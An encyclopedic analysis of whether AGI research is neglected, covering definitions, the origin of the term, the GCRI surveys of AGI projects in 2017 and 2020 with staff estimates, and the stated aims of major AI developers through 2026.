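# Is research on artificial general intelligence neglected? Project counts, funding and the claim of a taboo

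## What it would mean for AGI research to be neglected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, and many writers add that it must do so at least as well as a person. The founders of AI in the 1950s had something like it in mind. Most later research went into programs for particular tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, and some researchers have complained about this ever since. They claim that the failures of early AI made AGI a taboo, so that researchers who cared about their reputations avoided it. They also claim that very few people work on AGI directly, and that those who do have little funding.

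Whether AGI research is neglected in either sense depends on what counts as AGI research, what it is compared with, and the year, since a claim that was fair in 2005 may be out of date in 2026.

### AGI and its rival names

Narrow AI handles one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. A single AGI system would be able to run a factory, fly an aeroplane and analyse intelligence reports. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* relies on this distinction, and its definition of AGI requires only reasoning across a wide range of domains.

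"Human-level AI" is an older name, common before about 2010, for AI that matches people across most mental work. Such a program could work as an office clerk one year and be retrained as a bookkeeper the next. Andrew Ng, the founder of the research team Google Brain, co-organised a workshop on "human-level AI" at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ng looked back on it nearly seventeen years later in the letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, which used the newer name for the goal and described AGI as a system that can learn any mental task a typical person can.

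The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" cause more confusion, because philosophers and engineers mean different things by them. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that if the right program makes a computer behave as if it had a mind, the computer really has one. Someone who thinks a program understands a story because it can answer questions about it believes in strong AI in this sense. Engineers use the terms for levels of ambition. A program that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to check is weak AI, a tool for human thinking, while a program meant to learn medicine and then law, as a student might, would be strong AI. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) uses "weak AI" as another name for the mainstream of the field.

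There is no settled definition of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007, last updated in February 2026), an online introduction to the field, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes several readings of "general". On the most popular reading, an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve. On a mathematical reading, it can solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle; the standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run. On a looser reading, which fits Wang's own system, NARS, an AGI can attempt any problem it can represent, but may fail. Critics often attack a fourth reading, on which an AGI can solve all problems whatsoever, but Wang knows of no research project that has proposed it.

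Companies tend to define AGI by work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions, including OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also includes a December 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that the field still had no clear way of measuring progress towards AGI. They therefore drew on psychology and proposed testing systems on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults.

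These disagreements affect any count of AGI projects, because each count needs a rule for which teams to include, and that rule depends on how its author defines AGI. If AGI means solving the problems that humans can solve, the companies behind ChatGPT and its competitors are obvious candidates, but an author with a stricter definition might exclude them all.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned that artificial general intelligence and molecular manufacturing could set off a new arms race. He meant systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. The term did not spread at the time, and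 the people who later made it famous had not heard of Gubrud's paper.

Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin came upon the same term around 2002, while looking for a title for a collection of chapters by researchers with ambitious, general aims. Goertzel knew their working title, "Real AI", would annoy everybody whose AI it implied was not real, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the name but liked its echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He and Pennachin rejected "strong AI", which was already in use, because of the meaning Searle had given it and because calling other AI "weak" seemed needlessly insulting when Deep Blue, for example, played chess so well.

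(Accounts differ a little. Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, date the suggestion to 2001. Peter Voss, a contributor to the book, says that Goertzel, Legg and Voss coined the term together in 2002. Little hangs on it.)

In MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (2025), Legg remembers thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) likewise described a kind of work, which had until then "kept a very low profile" and differed from ordinary AI in its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term. The term AGI therefore first referred to a research aim, which makes AGI projects hard to count, since two teams can write similar programs with quite different hopes for them.

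A community then formed around AGI research. Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a workshop for about 40 researchers in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. A yearly AGI conference began at the University of Memphis in 2008, and a journal started in 2009. Goertzel said in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a main goal of building the community was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. People with that goal have an interest in describing their field as neglected, though the description may still be true.

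### The two claims

Ciro Santilli, a programmer who keeps a large personal website of notes, makes a blunt version of the taboo argument. Santilli writes that researchers in this century "have been very afraid of even trying" to build AGI, because anyone who tries risks being "considered a crank". Santilli blames the failures of earlier generations and the resulting AI winters, when funding and interest fell after promises went unmet. In Santilli's view, researchers then retreated to smaller problems, such as better designs for neural networks. Santilli grants that these problems have value, but thinks AI will probably never arrive if nobody keeps the final goal in view. As support, Santilli cites a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson complaining that concern for respectability had narrowed the field's ambitions.

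The claim of a taboo combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. Past failure may have made AGI disreputable without changing what many people worked on. Or researchers may have avoided AGI for a reason other than its reputation. *Toward the Starting Line* says the mainstream scaled down its ambitions because, after many attempts, nobody knew how to achieve AGI. From outside, a researcher who picks a solvable problem over an unsolvable one looks the same as a researcher who is afraid of ridicule. Even a real taboo would have held the field back only if the work it discouraged would have produced progress.

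It is also unclear which years Santilli means. The passage is undated, and it appears in *AI by capability* on the same page as a list of organisations that pursue AGI and a note of personal "AGI excitement" in 2025.

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (August 2023), Voss and Jovanović wrote that focused AGI development "has not been well funded or promoted". They complained of a "dearth of effort" and said that "only a tiny number" of the tens of thousands of AI researchers worked directly on AGI, but they gave no count. Their definition of AGI work is strict, since it includes only work that carries out an identified step in a detailed overall plan for reaching AGI. In their view, generative AI fails this test for technical reasons related to how large language models learn (the neural networks, trained to predict text, behind the leading AI systems of the 2020s). They also considered DeepMind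 to be working on AGI only "nominally".

The claim depends almost entirely on that rule. Someone who thinks large language models could lead to AGI could accept all of Voss and Jovanović's facts about 2023 and reach the opposite conclusion. Voss, of the company AIGO.ai, also has a stake in the matter because he co-designed a competing approach.

### Four measures and a denominator

AGI research could be neglected in four senses. It could have few teams, and so roughly as few separate attempts at the goal. It could have few people and little money. It could lack professional standing, so that a young researcher who admits to working on AGI loses a job offer or the respect of colleagues. Or it could explore too few technical approaches, since even in a large field nearly everyone may be trying the same thing. The taboo argument is mainly about standing. Voss and Jovanović complain about a lack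 of people and money, but much of their paper is about how effort is spread over approaches.

The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 50 AI teams with a total of 1,000 researchers and $200 million a year in funding. Three of the teams say they are building AGI. One is a company that trains large language models, with 280 researchers and $95 million a year. The other two are university groups that work on cognitive architectures, which are fixed overall designs for a mind. Each group has 10 researchers and $2.5 million a year.

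| Share of the country's AI research | All three teams count | Only the university groups count |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 6% | 4% |
| Researchers | 30% | 2% |
| Money | 50% | 2.5% |

AGI accounts for a small share of the teams in this country but half of the money. Because 95% of that money goes to one approach, a supporter of cognitive architectures could still truthfully say that their own approach is poorly funded. The right-hand column applies an inclusion rule like that of Voss and Jovanović, which excludes the company. AGI's share of the money then falls from a half to a fortieth, although spending has not changed. The table does not measure standing. The university groups might leave the word AGI out of their grant applications even while the company uses it on its recruiting posters.

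The shares in the table also depend on using all AI research as the denominator. If the country spends $10 billion a year on science as a whole, the same $100 million is 1% of it. AGI's share can also fall while its funding grows. If the AGI budget doubles to $200 million while all AI spending quadruples to $800 million, AGI's share drops from a half to a quarter.

The hardest comparison is between the effort AGI research receives and the effort it would deserve given what AGI could do. Voss and Jovanović make this comparison when they call the lack of funding surprising given AGI's "fantastic value" to humanity. Budget figures can't settle it, because it also requires estimates of what AGI is worth and what another million dollars would achieve. High stakes don't always justify more spending, either. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says AGI could help solve the world's problems or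 could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Someone who gives most weight to the catastrophe can agree that the stakes are immense and conclude that too many people are already building AGI.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

A survey of projects can show how many teams meet a published inclusion rule, but it will miss teams that keep quiet, as some have. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the 2006 workshop revealed many AI researchers with AGI interests, and even projects, which they did not discuss openly because of the risk to their reputations. Company statements, by contrast, overstate how much AGI research there is. Once AGI attracts investors, a firm has reason to claim it as a goal whatever its staff work on, and its headcount will include people who sell software. Budgets show where money went, but company accounts seldom separate AGI research from ordinary product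 work, and a well-funded field can still have a bad reputation among academics.

The most direct evidence about the field's standing is testimony, which can establish that particular people felt a stigma, but not how many others did or what they would have worked on without it. Opinion surveys reach far more people, but the answers vary with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the framing could shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same. Case histories can trace whether a given advance came from a team with general aims, but the findings depend on which cases are chosen. Publication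 counts can easily cover decades, but they depend entirely on the search terms. A search for "AGI" would miss Ng's workshop on human-level AI and include *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

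## The project surveys of 2017 and 2020

At least eleven surveys of AGI research had been published by 2017, but they compared the designs of selected systems, and none tried to list every team. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was an attempt to do so. Seth Baum is the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies dangers to humanity as a whole. The institute's *November Newsletter* announced the 99-page paper as the product of several months' work. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and called theirs only the second survey of AGI projects.

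Both surveys focus more on danger than on neglect. They count projects because one theoretical model that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cites predicts that teams racing to build AGI will skimp on safety more as the number of rivals grows. However, a project can be anything from one person's hobby to DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014.

### How the authors found and sorted projects

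For the first survey, Baum searched the eleven technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, Baum also used two online lists of AGI projects and keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. Most of these sources are biased towards people who publish papers or already belong to the AGI community. In 2020 the three authors updated this search and, to find other people, added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They also followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They did most of the work between June and September 2020.

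A project counted as active if it had left any visible trace in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The trace did not have to show progress towards AGI, because a team might be doing its research in private. The 2020 survey covered 2018 to 2020, so a project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active. Uber AI Labs is on the list, although Uber had already shut it down. The 2020 total is therefore the number of known projects that were active at some time in those three years, and fewer of them would have been running on any one day.

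The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute authors put each candidate into one of five groups:

- active AGI projects, which make up the count for 2020;
- AGI projects that were active in 2015–2017 but not afterwards, and about which the authors had something new to record;
- other notable projects, such as older AGI projects that had ended, work on hardware or safety, and the narrow-AI groups of large technology companies;
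- projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it;
- everything that they judged not worth including.

A team qualified for the first group if it was working towards AGI, even if it didn't use that name. Teams aiming at human-level AI or superintelligence also qualified, as did teams trying to simulate a brain on a computer. The rule was stricter for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A team working only on deep learning and related techniques had to say explicitly that it was trying to build AGI. This was partly because there were too many deep-learning teams to examine one by one, and counting them all would mainly have shown that many people were doing deep learning. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all.

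Finally, the authors classified each project by seven attributes: type of institution, availability of source code, military connections, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. They counted even a very slight military connection, such as a grant from a military agency for basic science. They assigned each project one lead country, though it could have partners in others. They accepted only goals that the project or its team had explicitly stated, so they did not assume that a company wanted to make money. They judged size by full-time staff and other signs, such as funding and publications, and if a group also did other work, they tried to measure only the AGI part.

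### What they found

Baum identified 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017. In 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 projects in 37 countries. It also used what it had learned since 2017 to revise that year's count to 70 projects in 36 countries. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, and another 15 projects had become active since 2017.

The table compares the three lists. All columns use the 2020 coding rules, and a project can appear under two types of institution or several goals.

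| | 2017, as published | 2017, as revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Source code freely available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
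| Goal: to benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Goal: to advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

In Baum's 2017 list, academic projects outnumbered private companies by almost two to one. In the 2020 list, private companies outnumbered academic projects by more than two and a half to one. Most of this reversal comes from the wider search, because 29 of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list were private companies, and the authors found 14 of those on Crunchbase.

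The number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15, even though the later search was wider and interest in AI was growing quickly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute authors attributed the fall mainly to project leaders leaving. SNePS, a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo with publications going back to 1969, ended when its leaders retired. The authors expected further losses because some of the remaining leaders were also fairly senior. If projects end when their founders leave, the field is not attracting many successors, and this is probably the best evidence of neglect in either survey. But it involves only a handful of projects, and some of the researchers had not left AGI. Claes Strannegård, for example, let Alice in Wonderland lapse but went on to lead Animats, which is on the 2020 list.

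Only 23 of the 37 countries led a project. The United States led 32 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four; Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, India two, and 15 other countries one each. (Two projects gave no location.) The remaining 14 countries supplied only partners. Six of them, including Denmark and Spain, are counted only because institutions there took part in the Human Brain Project, a large European programme of neuroscience and brain simulation run from Lausanne. None of the five projects led from China was larger than the survey's middle size class, and six of the nine projects with any Chinese involvement also involved the United States.

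Nine projects had military connections, mostly research funding from agencies such as the US Office of Naval Research. Two had more practical military work. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give computers common sense, had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism, and the company attached to Soar, a cognitive architecture, advertised military applications. The survey found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, but it was unclear whether 61 of the 72 projects had military ties.

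The projects' public statements about their goals are more flattering than informative. Of the 45 projects at for-profit companies, 26 stated a goal of benefiting humanity and only three gave profit as a goal, including Peter Voss's company, AGi3. Among all 72 projects, five stated transhumanist goals, such as benefiting advanced machines, three aimed to help animals and three aimed to help ecosystems. The survey found no stated goal for 18 projects.

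Safety got little attention. Besides the 18 projects with dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue, four dismissed it, and the authors found no evidence of any position for the other 38. They described a "widespread neglect of safety" among the projects. They worried that projects were building AGI with too little care, which is nearly the opposite of Voss's concern that too little was being done to build it.

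### The rise from 45 to 72

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's own figures show why the 60% rise in the headline count between the 2017 and 2020 surveys does not mean that the number of AGI projects grew by 60%.

Of the 45 projects in the first survey, 33 were still active in 2020. The other 39 projects on the 2020 list were new to the authors. They found 26 of these through methods Baum had not used in 2017: 14 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader's suggestion. The older methods turned up the other 13. With those methods alone, the 2020 count would have been 33 + 13 = 46, one more than in 2017, so nearly all of the apparent increase comes from the wider search.

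The revised figure for 2017 leads to the same conclusion. Of the 39 newly listed projects, 24 were already active in 2017. Another project missing from the original list, BasicAI, was active in 2017 but had since stopped. Adding these 25 projects to the original 45 gives 70 for 2017, compared with 72 in 2020.

This second comparison isn't quite fair. Six of the 70 projects had no public presence in 2017, and the authors learned about them only from websites that appeared later. Any equally quiet projects in 2020 are missing from the 72. The authors suggest there may have been about six of these too, in which case the true comparison would be 70 with 78, a modest rise.

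But the count for 2017 has gaps too, because some projects had ended before anyone looked for them on Crunchbase or GitHub. Of Baum's original 45 projects, 12 (27%) had become inactive by 2020. Of the 25 others later traced back to 2017, only one had. It seems unlikely that small companies and hobby projects last so much longer than university groups. If they had ended at the same rate, the 24 survivors would imply about 33 projects in 2017, so the revised count would be missing about eight. The 2020 survey anticipates this objection, noting that profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub tend to stay online after a project ends. Even so, Automorph, which is listed in the survey's appendix of excluded projects, is a likely omission. It explicitly aimed at AGI, and its founder ran it from April to September 2017.

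Adding eight to 70 also gives 78. These corrections are rough, and the exact match is a coincidence, but they have opposite effects of about the same size. The number of AGI projects probably changed very little between 2017 and 2020. Since AI research was expanding rapidly, AGI's share of all AI teams probably fell.

### How many people worked on AGI in 2020

The number of projects is a poor measure of effort, because Drayker, a Brazilian project with one visible team member, counts as much as DeepMind. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveys don't include a total for staff, but their size classes allow a rough estimate.

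The lowest estimate in the table uses the bottom of each class and assumes one person for each small project. The highest uses the top of each class. The middle estimate uses the midpoint, except that it assumes 100 people for each large project because the authors describe the largest teams as having over 100.

| Size class | Full-time staff per project | Projects | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
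| Small | About 5 or fewer | 30 | 30 | 75 | 150 |
| Small-medium | About 5–15 | 23 | 115 | 230 | 345 |
| Medium | About 15–30 | 13 | 195 | 293 | 390 |
| Medium-large | About 30–50 | 2 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Large | About 50 or more | 4 | 200 | 400 | No limit |
| All projects | | 72 | 600 | 1,078 | No limit |

On the middle estimate, about 1,100 people worked on AGI projects in 2020. The main source of uncertainty is the size of four large projects: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project, and Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain. If each had 100 people, the four would have 37% of the total staff. With 250 each, they would have 60% of about 1,700 people, and with 500 each, 75% of about 2,700.

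An average of 100 is probably too low. The Human Brain Project listed 140 participating institutions, and two full-time people at each would make 280. A reasonable estimate is that the 72 projects had between 1,000 and 3,000 staff, though the lower bound is more certain than the upper.

Even the lowest estimate of 600 is not a strict minimum. The authors also considered funding, publications and other signs when they classed projects by size, so a project's staff count could fall outside the range for its class. They also had to guess how much of a group's work was on AGI. Microsoft Research AI brought together more than 100 researchers, but they put it in the medium-large class because much of its work was not on AGI. Some projects published no staff list, so the authors inferred their size from LinkedIn.

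The uneven spread of staff across projects is clearer than the total number of staff. The 53 projects in the two smallest size classes make up 74% of the list but, on the middle estimate, only 28% of the staff. Some barely existed as organisations. Astrum, a Canadian company that aimed to achieve AGI within ten years, may have had no full-time employees after its founder took a job elsewhere.

The second survey's wider search added 39 projects, of which 25 were small, 12 small-medium and two medium. Together they had about 230 staff on the middle estimate. They more than doubled the number of known projects active in 2020, from 33 to 72, but increased the known staff by only about a quarter. The first survey also seems unlikely to have missed any large public project, since the second found no new large ones.

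Some of the 72 projects were connected, so the count overstates the number of independent attempts at AGI. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog, an open-source project, and SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs that used OpenCog's technology. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy. The list also has separate entries for Pei Wang's system NARS and a variation on it created by a research assistant in his group at Temple University.

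Whether these figures amount to neglect depends partly on which projects are counted. Two of the four large projects were simulating brains, and the survey included them because it treats a working brain simulation as a kind of AGI. It excluded the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan as basic neuroscience. Someone who thinks a simulated mouse brain is also basic neuroscience would remove Blue Brain, and perhaps the Human Brain Project. Voss and Jovanović, with their stricter rule, considered DeepMind an AGI project in name only. Without the four large projects, 68 remain, with about 680 people in total, or an average of ten each.

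Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023 of "tens of thousands" of AI researchers. If there were 20,000, the 680 people would be about 3% of that number, and the 1,078 in the table about 5%. These percentages are crude because they compare staff of all kinds in 2020 with researchers in 2023, but they suggest that AGI was a minority interest by headcount in 2020, as Voss and Jovanović said it was in 2023. If the large projects had 500 people each, however, the share would be 13%, which is hard to call tiny.

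### What the search could have missed

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes its count of 72 projects as a lower bound. Its researchers searched mainly in English. They found He4o, a small Chinese project whose description they read through Google Translate, but they must have missed any projects that had no English keywords. They also used only public information, so a company working quietly before its launch would not appear. Both kinds of omission would mostly affect the number of small teams and have little effect on the staff estimate.

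A secret government programme would matter much more, because a single one could be larger than all the small projects together. The surveys found no evidence of one, but a military that wanted AGI for strategic purposes would have good reason to hide the work. The results therefore support only the conclusion that governments had no large AGI projects in the open.

Other errors come from judgement. The 2020 survey borrows Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set" and acknowledges that other people could read the same websites and draw the boundary elsewhere. Changes in the coding give some idea of how much this matters. The 2020 survey coded 46 data points differently from Baum's 2017 survey. In 22 cases the project itself had changed. The other 24, more than half, came from changes to the coding rules (18) and corrections of earlier mistakes or oversights (six).

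The authors also coded some projects generously. They counted Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, as active on AGI safety because it advertised its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. That sounds more like a description of a product than of a research programme. The counts for stated goals and safety deserve less trust than those for country or type of institution.

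### AGI in name only

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also separately listed 39 projects that associated themselves with AGI but showed little or no work on it. (By coincidence, 39 projects were also new to the main list.) Most were small companies on Crunchbase or projects on GitHub. They included a checkers program, a code library for handling dates and times, and an investment platform whose website no longer worked. Medsis, a medical technology company, mentioned AGI in its Crunchbase profile but nowhere on its own website.

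These 39 are not part of the 72. If the authors had accepted every claim, they would have listed 111 projects, more than a third of them with no AGI research to show. Some of the 39 may have been doing such research privately. The authors suspected that others used the term to attract attention, which would mean that AGI had become "a valuable brand".

This is evidence against the claim of a taboo, at least in its strongest form. A medical company that advertises AGI without working on it evidently either doesn't expect the term to make it look like a crank or thinks the attention is worth the risk. But the companies wanted customers and investors, so their use of the term is little evidence of its standing among academics.

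### Google Brain and other deep-learning groups

Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, is not among the 72 projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2020 survey lists it with the other notable projects because it was "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had done some AGI work with DeepMind. A careful search also found no AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony or Twitter. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the survey found no sign that the company's AI project was trying to.

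Some of the large companies qualified on thin evidence. Baidu Research is on the list because it claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, though by 2020 this no longer seemed to be an important theme for the group. Tencent AI Lab did not mention AGI among its research interests, but it qualified after Tencent reported that a program for playing a video game would ultimately help the company develop AGI. Facebook qualified through a single project, CommAI, which aimed to develop general-purpose assistants and was classed as medium-sized.

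The surveys are therefore better evidence about declared aims than about the research that might lead to AGI. Selecting projects by their declared aims is the right way to count teams that were openly trying to build AGI, and Google Brain's absence even supports the complaint that well-equipped laboratories were aiming at something else. But this rule could leave out most of the research that was useful for building AGI.

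The authors acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape "would look substantially different" from the one they had described, and they recommended more research on whether it could. The question was open in 2020 and has become more pressing with the success of large language models, which are products of deep learning. The authors did not estimate the staff of the groups they excluded, so we can't tell from their figures how much the total of about 1,100 would rise if those groups were included.

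## Counts of AGI developers since 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute left Google Brain out of its 2020 count of AGI projects. Google has since merged the team with DeepMind, as Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes. The merger did not increase the number of AGI projects, but it put a leading deep-learning group inside an organisation that aims at AGI.

Several recent lists of AI developers are narrower in scope than the 2020 survey. A database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is for companies that train their own models as a core part of their business. It covered seven in September 2025. It had no formal criteria for inclusion, but its compilers gave priority to companies near the frontier of general-purpose AI and to the most commercially significant ones, according to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* names nine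 companies that intend to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares six laboratories founded since 2024.

None of these lists includes the hobby projects and tiny companies that made up most of the 2020 survey, so their counts can't be compared with its total of 72 projects.

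### What became of the 2020 projects

Two of the four large projects of 2020, both of which simulated brains, have ended. The Human Brain Project finished in 2023, after its planned ten years, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. The other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, are now far larger than any project on the 2020 list. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, according to the tax return that Epoch AI uses, and now has thousands.

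Large companies have absorbed some of the rest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious, one of the two medium-large projects, in 2022. Marcus Hutter, the leader of AIXI, was already on leave at DeepMind when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did its survey. Facebook, listed only for its CommAI project, is now Meta, and its AI division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Some small projects continue with the same people. Pei Wang revised an online introduction to AGI in February 2026, which would probably be enough to keep NARS on the list. Peter Voss, who led AGi3 in 2020, was writing from AIGO.ai in 2023.

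The twelve projects on Baum's list that stopped between the two surveys are the best guide to what happens to a typical small project. Microsoft bought one of them, the Montreal company Maluuba, and dissolved it. DSO-CA, at Singapore's national defence laboratory, became inactive when its leader left. Several leaders of university projects found other work. Itamar Arel of DeSTIN moved to two companies, Syntiant and McD Tech Labs, Joscha Bach of MicroPsi joined the AI Foundation, and Pat Langley of Icarus became a professor at the University of Auckland. So researchers usually stayed in AI after their projects ended, though they may have given up on AGI.

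If the 2020 projects stopped at the same rate as the earlier ones, between 39 and 48 of the 72 would still count as active in 2026. The lower figure takes the three-year survival rate of the projects in the first survey, 33 out of 45, and applies it twice. The higher figure does the same with the revised list for 2017, from which 57 out of 70 survived, and is probably an overestimate. Both figures are extrapolations, and the years since 2020 were unusual. The success of large language models may have brought investors to small AGI companies or led their founders to join OpenAI.

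### What the large developers say they want

Most of the largest AI developers have said they are working towards AGI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, collected their statements on an undated web page. The page lists the companies alongside models from around early 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so the statements are at least that old. Aguirre opposes the race to build AGI and has a reason to overstate the companies' ambitions, but nearly all the entries quote a company or its leader.

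The table gives the wording from that page, except that Anthropic's comes from the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

| Developer | Stated aim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is safe and benefits all of humanity" | By early 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, its chief executive: the sale to Google included an agreement to pursue "research into general AI, or sometimes called AGI" | By early 2025 |
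| Meta | To "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available" | By early 2025 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder: the overarching goal is "to build a good AGI" | By early 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | By early 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its chief executive: to "explore the essence of AGI" | By early 2025 |
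| Alibaba | Better models and more reinforcement learning "will propel us closer to achieving AGI" | By early 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | To develop video-generating technology as a route to AGI | By early 2025 |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | October 2026 |

These statements differ in strength. OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence say what they intend to build. Alibaba expresses confidence in a method. The Zhipu entry is a newspaper's account of why the company was working on video. DeepSeek's wish to explore the essence of AGI is vague, although the company also wrote of "our shared AGI goals" on GitHub.

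OpenAI's mission statement has changed too. The original was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which OpenAI could in principle have pursued without building AGI. The later version commits it to building AGI. OpenAI had already been trying to do so for years, which shows that a mission statement can lag well behind the work.

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Aguirre lists it among companies that have "explicitly stated" an intention to develop AGI or superintelligence, but the entry on Anthropic doesn't support this. According to the entry, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026, but he had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. Aguirre includes the company because many people would regard powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, as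 equivalent to AGI.

Anthropic's own documents also avoid the term "AGI". When it announced its share offering, Anthropic (2026) described its mission on its website as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating the risks. The phrase about "advanced AI" in the table is from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has legal weight because the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Neither statement mentions superintelligence, and either could describe a company with much more modest plans.

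In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. This means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, which can then do the next round of research. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2020 survey describes recursive self-improvement as the usual proposed route to superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is aiming at least as high as the companies that use the word AGI, although this isn't clear from its mission alone.

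### Laboratories founded since 2024

The six new laboratories in FutureSearch's count all have well-known founders. Misha Laskin's Reflection AI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence started in 2024, and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs started in late 2025, and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop in August 2026.

FutureSearch calls all six "AGI" companies, but puts the term in quotation marks. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case, since it says it will make nothing else. FutureSearch says Silver is betting that a different technical approach will win the race to AGI. LeCun speaks of human-level AI and says nobody will reach it with large language models. Discovery Loop intends to automate research, and FutureSearch asks whether it is an AGI company. In December 2026 the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*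 page, relaying the Financial Times, described the company's aim as speeding up scientific progress with AI. A firm could do that profitably with other companies' models, without trying to build a general one.

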